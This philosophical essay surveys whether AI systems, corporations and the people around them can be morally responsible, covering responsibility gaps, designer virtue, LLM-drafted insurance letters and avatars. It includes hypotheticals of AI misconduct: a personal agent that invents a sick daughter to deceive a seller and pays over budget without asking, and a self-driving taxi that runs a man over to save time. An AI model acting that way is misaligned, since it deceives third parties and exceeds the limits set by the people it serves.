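List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that we should treat corporations and AI systems alike. Both can be agents in the sense that they represent how things are, have goals, and act on those goals in light of their representations. People and procedures play the role in a corporation that electronics plays in a machine, so List suggests that we can view a corporation as a kind of AI system.

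List considers an agent responsible only if it can judge its options as right or wrong and respond to that judgment, has the information it needs to do so, and controls its choice. He does not require consciousness. A well-organized company can meet these requirements through its compliance department and ethics committee, and outsiders can argue with it about what it ought to do. List sees no reason in principle why a machine could not meet them too, though he did not claim that any yet did. He wants regulators to allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems are fit to be held responsible or their legal representatives take over the responsibility.

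Hakli and Mäkelä, two philosophers in Helsinki, argue in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, a 2016 conference paper, that neither groups nor robots are morally responsible. The members of a group give it its purpose, design its decision procedure, and remain in control of everything it does through them, so they think it would be unfair to blame the group itself. They acknowledge that this argument does not fully apply to robots, which can act without continuous human control.

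In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, Hakli and Mäkelä (2019) base their argument about robots on how an agent acquired its values, using a story by the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day and loves it. Her colleague Beth values many other things more, until their dean hires brainwashers to give her Ann's values. Beth now thinks and works like Ann, but only Ann is autonomous. Hakli and Mäkelä think that even a robot with every capacity a moral agent needs, including consciousness and emotions, would resemble Beth, because engineers gave it its basic motives and it cannot get rid of them. Learning would not change this, because a machine needs a built-in objective, such as a reward to maximize, before it can learn anything. They add that if robots cannot be moral agents, robots also cannot bear part of the responsibility as members of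 a human-robot team.

Human beings do not choose their first motives either, and few of us could give up wanting to avoid pain. Hakli and Mäkelä reply that engineering a character is closer to brainwashing than to an ordinary upbringing. But they also say that compulsion in Mele's sense needs no manipulator, so it is unclear why evolution would not count as compulsion. A more promising difference is that people can question and change their values. Hakli and Mäkelä give the example of a soldier's son who becomes a mercenary, begins to question his values and later becomes a peace activist. If this ability is what makes him responsible, an agent's history matters less than what it can now change about itself.

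The Bucharest team replies to List in a footnote, saying that their four conditions give them strong reasons to remain sceptical of his position. This reply doesn't address the comparison with corporations, because a corporation may fail the same conditions. People set its purposes, and it has no experience or moral personality of its own. Constantinescu cannot simply adopt the Helsinki argument either, since it would also rule out corporate responsibility.

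She could answer that a corporation contains people who understand right and wrong. If a customer complains about a dangerous procedure, an employee can see the point and persuade colleagues to change it. An AI system has no members to do this for it. The answer also suits her description of corporations as "secondary moral agents". List anticipates it and replies that it doesn't matter how an organization responds to moral reasons, as long as it does. He accepts that a machine would need some other mechanism, which is difficult to build. The answer is also risky for Constantinescu, because if a corporation gets its moral capacities from its members, an individualist will ask why we should blame anyone but them.

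Constantinescu and Kaptein blame corporations because corporations can change their practices, and a better answer would start there. A board can abandon a line of business or rewrite the company's aims, but the AI systems the team had in mind could not revise the goals people gave them. This explains the difference without appealing to feelings or consciousness, and it leads to the same conclusion as the Helsinki philosophers' about robots, but not about groups. The argument would not apply to a machine that could revise its goals in response to criticism.

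### Blame without punishment

Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024), in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, argue that AI systems can be blameworthy in a weaker sense. If someone steps on your foot to hurt you, you can rightly think her cruel and disapprove, but not if another person pushed her, because then the act reveals nothing bad about her. Philosophers call this responsibility in the attributability sense, and it does not imply that she deserves punishment or owes anyone an explanation.

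Altehenger and colleagues compare two taxi drivers who care only about profit. Travis, a human, finds a man lying in a narrow lane at night. Stopping would take time and nobody is watching, so he runs the man over. Tesber, a self-driving taxi, does the same for the same reason. Travis is blameworthy because he lacks any desire to avoid killing people, and this explains why he runs the man over. Altehenger and colleagues argue that the same holds for Tesber. On most leading theories, a desire is a disposition to act or a state of a reward-based learning system, and a machine can have either.

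They also answer the Helsinki argument. Travis is ruthless whether a terrible childhood or manipulation by evil neuroscientists made him so. Likewise, the origin of Tesber's motives makes no difference to what its behaviour expresses.

Their account of why toddlers and dogs escape such blame is less convincing. They say a missing desire explains an action only if the agent could easily have had that desire. Biology keeps a toddler from having a sophisticated desire not to kill, whereas a programmer could easily have given one to Tesber. But this concerns what the programmer could have done, so it seems a better reason to blame the programmer than the taxi.

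The Bucharest team could accept that Tesber's behaviour is ruthless, much as Constantinescu and Crisp accept that a robot's behaviour can be virtuous. But the team would deny that this makes Tesber a moral agent, because it may never have been able to weigh the man's life against the delay.

### The test on a personal agent of late 2026

The team's conclusion concerned the AI systems of 2021 and 2022, and an advisor that could only give advice. A hypothetical personal agent of late 2026 sends email and buys things through its user's accounts. Elena asks it to find her a used piano for under 1,000 euros. It finds one for 1,300, writes to the seller that Elena's daughter is recovering from a long illness and dreams of playing, negotiates a lower price and pays. Elena has no daughter, and she sees the email only afterwards.

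The causation condition is now easier to meet, because the agent wrote and sent the lie and Elena did not make the final decision. She set the goal, but an employer also sets the goal for a buyer who lies to a supplier, and we still blame the buyer because the lie was his idea. Aristotle's doctor, too, deliberates about how to heal, not whether to. The agent meets the condition if choosing the means is enough, but not if it must also choose the end.

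Whether AI systems can act freely is still disputed. The philosopher Frank Martela studied two agents built on large language models and found that they have goal-directed agency, make genuine choices and control their actions, according to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*. He relies on a functional idea of free will, which List (2025) also defends in *Can AI systems have free will?* On this view, a system's free will depends on whether we have good explanatory reasons to see it as an intentional agent, not on whether its algorithms are unpredictable. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 critique of List, cites studies in which people ascribe free will to robots only if they presume the robots are conscious. Those studies show how people use the term, but requiring consciousness would also rule out corporations.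 The team's condition requires more than functional free will, since the agent must act on its own will, and training shaped the aims of Elena's agent.

The agent meets the knowledge condition better than the others. It can search Elena's messages, look up the seller and ask Elena when it is unsure. Nothing it had read mentioned a daughter, and it didn't need a personal history to know that it had made the daughter up.

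Deliberation is the most disputed condition. If Elena asks what was wrong with the email, the agent can explain that the email deceived the seller and cost him money. For List, this would count in the agent's favour if such reasons also affected what it did next time. Constantinescu and Crisp could still call the explanation competence without comprehension. The agent's lie does not show which view is right, because people also lie when they could state the reasons against it.

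## The people and organizations responsible for AI systems

If an AI system cannot be blamed for the harm it does, we have to look at the people who build, sell, supervise and use it. The CoMoRe team examined their responsibility in its prize-winning 2021 paper on Responsible AI. People use that term loosely for efforts to make AI ethical, from privacy rules to blame for an accident. The team tried to give it a definite moral meaning using Aristotle's virtues.

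### Why rules are not enough

One way to make AI responsible would be to turn a moral theory into an algorithm. Engineers could program a system to produce as much happiness as possible, for example, or never to treat a person merely as a means. The team calls this the top-down approach and gives three reasons against it:

- The theories presuppose something like a person. For Kant, only an agent that can give itself the moral law is responsible.
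- Rules inside a machine tempt people to leave ethics to the machine, until their own part shrinks to ticking boxes.
- The theories have problems of their own. Duties can conflict, and a machine that maximizes happiness might sacrifice everyone to what Robert Nozick called a utility monster, a creature with an enormous capacity for pleasure.

The danger that people will leave ethics to the machine seems the most serious of these. A system can follow a Kantian rule without being a Kantian agent, much as a till can block alcohol sales after midnight without understanding why. Conflicts of duty are a problem for Aristotle's ethics too, as in his example of a tyrant who holds a man's parents and orders him to do something shameful.

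The team's larger complaint is about what the paper's subtitle calls "the hard problem of context", which is that rules are general but people act in particular situations. The team cites the Moral Machine experiment, a survey about whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable crash. Answers fell into Western, Eastern and Southern clusters, and people in the Southern cluster preferred saving the young more strongly than people in the Eastern one. Other research suggests that we want machines to make utilitarian choices when our well-being is not involved, but to respect duties when our lives are at stake. The team concludes that a system insensitive to context is bound to fail.

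These findings show that no single rule will please everybody, but the right answer may still be the same everywhere, so a car that followed local opinion could act wrongly. The preference for duties when our own lives are at stake looks more like self-interest than moral insight.

### Practical wisdom and learning machines

Aristotle treats practical wisdom as the virtue that deals with context. In his account of the intellectual (dianoetic) virtues, scientific knowledge (*episteme*), the grasp of first principles (*nous*) and theoretical wisdom (*sophia*) concern what is necessary and eternal, while skill in making things (*techne*) and practical wisdom concern what could be otherwise. The team allows that a machine-learning system might display *nous* or *episteme*, which it thinks require only study. Practical wisdom requires practice, and nobody can have the virtues of character without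 practical wisdom. Those virtues also grow out of appetites and desires trained by good habits, and a machine has no appetites.

The division doesn't fit learning machines well. *Episteme* is knowledge of things that cannot be otherwise, as in geometry, but a system trained on a million traffic scenes has learned about particular cases, which practical wisdom is concerned with. The argument about desire is stronger, because a wise person has to care about getting the case right, but it would also count against corporations.

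### What the team asks of designers

The paper uses a three-part scheme from the computer scientist Virginia Dignum. One part, "ethics by design", is about how the machine behaves. A machine that met Aristotle's conditions would have to choose its own purposes and act without supervision. The team asks whether anyone should want such a machine or could rightly use it as a servant, and prefers to think of AI systems as tools.

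"Ethics in design" is about the choices people make while building the system. They have to watch for their own biases and protect users' privacy, and the team hopes that practical standards, such as those of the engineers' association IEEE, will help them. "Ethics for designers" is about the designers' character. The team proposes ethical counselling throughout a project, and training tailored to the technology and workplace that uses stories, scenarios and thought experiments. A code of conduct alone does not seem to be enough, since a study the team cites suggests that existing codes do not affect software developers' decisions.

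How human a robot looks is one of these design choices, and it matters most when the robot is for children. In their 2022 paper on friendship, the four authors argue that a robot can help a child exercise virtues. If so, it can also help a child form bad habits, and adults are responsible for both. Suppose a toy robot plays board games with a six-year-old, always lets him win and never objects when he cheats. He may learn that cheating has no consequences. The designers chose how the robot responds, and a parent or teacher who watches the games can step in. The boy is hardly to blame, because in Aristotle's view a child does not yet choose in the full sense.

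### Whether better designers would settle who is to blame

The team connects training for future conduct with blame for past conduct by arguing that designers who neglect their character now will act badly later, and will then be to blame. That is plausible, but a judgment of character, like Astola's judgment of a group, does not establish who is to blame for a particular harm. Better designers would make harm rarer, but even if every designer were wise and careful, nobody would be to blame for a failure that none of them could have foreseen, so the gap that Matthias described would remain.

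Training affects blame indirectly. A designer who has spent a week on cases of biased data can no longer say she had never heard of the problem. Aristotle does not accept ignorance caused by carelessness as an excuse, and a designer ought to know more after training.

The team concedes that nobody can guarantee an ethical decision every time, no matter how virtuous the people around the machine are. This is hard to reconcile with an earlier passage in the same paper, where the team calls human supervision of the system's learning "a guarantee" that its decisions are responsible. The team defends its proposal by arguing that we should compare it with the available alternatives, not with a perfect solution. That is a good reason to train designers, but it does not settle who is to blame.

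The paper also ties responsibility to the standards of a moral community at a given time, which may excuse designers too easily. If a whole industry releases its products after a weekend of testing, a designer who does the same has met her community's standards. The mechanics in the aircraft-maintenance company could have used the same defense. The team recognizes this danger. It warns that focusing only on developers can hide questionable business practices, and it wants training to change organizations as well as individuals.

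### Many people around one language model

Uszkai, Voinea and Gibea argued in 2021 that managers should not hand moral decisions to an AI advisor. This fits the team's later view that Adam remains responsible after following the app's advice. A manager who closes a factory on an app's recommendation is likewise still responsible for closing it. The temptation to defer to an app may be greater in a company, where people already pass blame to each other and could also say "the system recommended it".

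Constantinescu and Kaptein's 2015 model covered only a company and its employees. Their *Responsibility Gaps, LLMs & Organisations: Many Agents, Many Levels, and Many Interactions* (2025) discusses large language models, the AI systems that write text on request. CORDIS lists it among the publications of Constantinescu's avatar project.

An imaginary insurer shows why that model needs more agents and more levels. The insurer licenses a language model to draft letters about claims. Its written procedure requires a clerk, Irina, to check every draft against the customer's policy. But her head of department expects two hundred letters a day, so Irina skims the drafts, like everyone else in the office. One draft refuses a valid claim because the language model has misread an exclusion. Irina approves the draft, and a family pays for a new roof that its policy covered.

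This case is much like that of the aircraft company, and on the 2015 model Irina and the insurer can both be highly responsible. But that model has no separate place for the head of department, who set the quota, or for the developer, which may have known that its product misreads exclusions and left this out of the documentation. The developer shares neither the insurer's rules nor its culture, so the two cannot reinforce each other in quite the same way as a company and its staff. They could still influence each other more loosely. If the insurer never reports errors, the developer has less reason to correct them, and Irina keeps receiving them.

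The language model does not share the blame, at least if it fails the Moral Responsibility Test, but it does affect how much blame the others deserve. A fluent letter gives Irina less reason to suspect a mistake than a clumsy one would, which partly excuses her. The insurer should have expected this when it decided how much time a check needs.

Adding agents also makes responsibility harder to work out, because there is one relationship to examine between two parties but ten among five. A wider model can help an investigator avoid overlooking anyone, but she cannot use it to determine how much blame each party deserves without a measure of responsibility, which the 2015 paper already lacked.

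### Whether there is a gap at all

Some philosophers think there is no responsibility gap. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* divides them into those who think there is no responsibility to assign and those who think our ordinary methods assign it to the right person. In *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?*, Constantinescu (2025) mentions Daniel Tigard, who thinks there is no gap once we are clear about the concepts. She also mentions List, who thinks the AI system itself may be the one to hold responsible.

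The insurer's case supports the trust in ordinary methods. An investigator would find the quota within a day, and nobody would need a new theory to blame the person who set it. But somebody in that case was careless. Suppose instead that the developer tested the product properly, the insurer ran its own trials, and Irina had plenty of time and read the draft with care, but none of them could have foreseen or spotted the error. By ordinary methods, nobody is then to blame. Those who deny the gap can simply call this a misfortune, as Matthias did with the rover lost in a sandstorm.

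Kiener (2025), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that many agents are responsible for the harm that AI causes, and that the difficulty is dealing with so many of them in practice. He calls this responsibility abundance, the opposite of a responsibility gap. Constantinescu and Kaptein's view fits with his, because if responsibility has no fixed total, any number of people can be highly responsible for the same outcome. But having many candidates does not give any of them the control or knowledge that blame requires. In the version of the insurer's case where everyone took care, each person added to the list would also have an excuse.

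Even where many people are to blame, the victim may not be able to reach any of them. Vallor and Vierkant, in *Find the Gap*, describe a "vulnerability gap". Software lacks the moral and emotional experience that would make it vulnerable to blame, and the people around it seldom have roles in which those they harm can hold them to account. The family with the damaged roof can write to the insurer, but the reply may come from the same language model. The family may be left without money, an explanation or an apology, and Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, notes that gaps can make all three hard to obtain. An insurance fund can pay without finding a culprit, and an engineer can explain an error that was nobody's fault, but an apology for wrongdoing has to come from someone who did wrong.

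Veluwenkamp's *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* proposes replacing the single idea of a responsibility gap with two. In an "epistemic responsibility gap", it is hard to identify who is to blame. In a "control misalignment", the problem is how people divide control over the system. Kiener's abundance could produce many epistemic gaps, since it is hard to pick out the guilty among dozens of contributors. A better record of who decided what would help in those cases, but not in cases where no one was guilty.

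Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, reduces the responsibility gap to two older problems, the problem of many hands and the problem of collective agency. The problem of many hands is that when many people contribute to an outcome, it is hard to hold any one of them responsible for it. The gap is a case of this problem if we look for responsible individuals, but we can instead give up on individuals and accept that collectives may be responsible. Constantinescu and Kaptein would not want to give up on either individuals or collectives, because they blame the company and its employees together.

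The reduction works well for the insurer, but less well for someone who works alone. Suppose a farmer trains a robot to spray weeds in his own field. It learns to treat a certain shade of yellow as a weed, crosses the boundary and sprays his neighbour's beehives. The farmer trained and used the robot himself, without an organization. Llorca Albareda could count the people who wrote the original software among the many hands, but they knew no more than the farmer about what the robot would learn in his field. Whether the farmer is to blame depends on whether he was careless in not testing the robot near the boundary first, rather than on how many people were involved.

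Danaher suggests that somebody could simply accept responsibility for tragic choices, where every option is morally bad in some way. The paper on healthcare AI extends this suggestion to choices made under uncertainty that nobody can remove, such as a radiologist's decision to defer to an AI system. Accepting responsibility in advance can give the radiologist new duties to her patients, such as explaining an error and helping to put it right, but it cannot make her blameworthy for a diagnosis that no one could have improved.

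In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, Oimann and Tollon trace part of the dispute to a disagreement, older than AI, over reactive attitudes, which are feelings such as resentment that we have in response to what people do to us. Someone who puts these attitudes at the centre of responsibility will worry about harm that leaves resentment without a proper target, while someone who thinks responsibility is mainly about preventing and repairing harm has less reason to worry.

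### Avatars that act for a person

Constantinescu's European project, which runs until the end of 2028, examines whether people become more or less responsible when they act through avatars, which are digital or robotic stand-ins for a person. The University of Bucharest (2023) presented it as a continuation of CoMoRe. According to CORDIS's *Moral responsibility in emergent avatar communities*, it will study how people, organizations and avatars affect each other's responsibility. The effect may be mutually enhancing or "perhaps decreasing". Constantinescu and Kaptein raised the possibility of a decrease in 2015 but did not pursue it.

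Her 2025 paper is about generative AI avatars that imitate a particular person, who controls them some of the time. Such an avatar might translate its user's speech during an online lecture, or steady a robot's hand while the user guides its arm from another city. Paula Sweeney had already pointed out an epistemic gap: nobody really knows whether an avatar in a new situation will decide as its user would have. Constantinescu adds a control gap and calls the two together a proxy gap, in which nobody is to blame for what the avatar did on the user's behalf.

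The control gap comes from what Constantinescu calls the proxy-control paradox, in which users must give up control over the process to get more control over the outcome. The lecturer reaches an audience whose language she does not speak, but cannot choose the words. Constantinescu compares her to a pilot who hands over to the autopilot in poor visibility. If the plane crashes, we do not automatically blame the pilot. Investigators find out what happened, and they may blame him if he used the autopilot in conditions where he knew it made mistakes.

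Constantinescu fears that avatar users will not get the same fair hearing, because the avatar looks and sounds like them. She cites an experiment by Aymerich-Franch, Kishore and Slater in which participants experienced a robot's body as their own. When the robot insulted someone in the participant's voice, without being told to, participants felt guilty and wanted to apologize. The experiment shows how readily users blame themselves, but it is weaker evidence that other people would blame them.

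She holds that we can rightly blame the user only under four conditions:

- Understanding: the user knows that generative AI will shape, and often take over, what the avatar says and does.
- Personalization: the training data reflect the user's own values and goals, and any additional data fit them.
- Veto: the user can stop the avatar along the way.
- Outcome: the avatar really does give the user more control over the result, and its maker has disclosed the risks.

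If a condition fails, either an organization is to blame or there is a genuine responsibility void. A mistranslation, for example, is not the user's fault. Constantinescu also considers a translation that is correct but unwise. At the White House summit in 1987, Ronald Reagan called himself and Mikhail Gorbachev "adversaries". The usual Russian word sounds ugly, so the interpreter chose the word for "competitors", and Gorbachev took it well. An avatar that worked exactly as designed might have used the usual word.

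These conditions excuse too much if they are all necessary for responsibility. Suppose a landlord sends an avatar with only generic training to negotiate with his tenants, because he can't be bothered to personalize it, and it threatens one of them with eviction. Constantinescu's account would excuse him because the personalization condition isn't met. Yet he let an avatar speak for him that hadn't been trained on his values, which seems a reason to blame him more. The account would also excuse a user who fails the understanding condition because he never reads the warnings. The lawgivers Aristotle describes would punish both for carelessness. The conditions need an exception for users who are at fault for not meeting them, much as Constantinescu already allows us to blame the pilot for a bad decision to hand over.

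They work better for people who cannot choose their avatar system. Constantinescu notes that employees often can't, and in that case she would blame the organization or accept a responsibility void. In one customer service design she describes, an operator oversees three or more conversations at once while avatars do most of the talking. An operator who is busy with one customer cannot stop what an avatar is telling another, so in practice she can seldom use her veto. The company decided how many conversations she has to watch, just as Irina's head of department decided how many letters Irina has to check. Constantinescu recommends avatars that leave a person partly in control over fully autonomous ones, and wants organizations to state explicitly how they would answer for what their avatars do.
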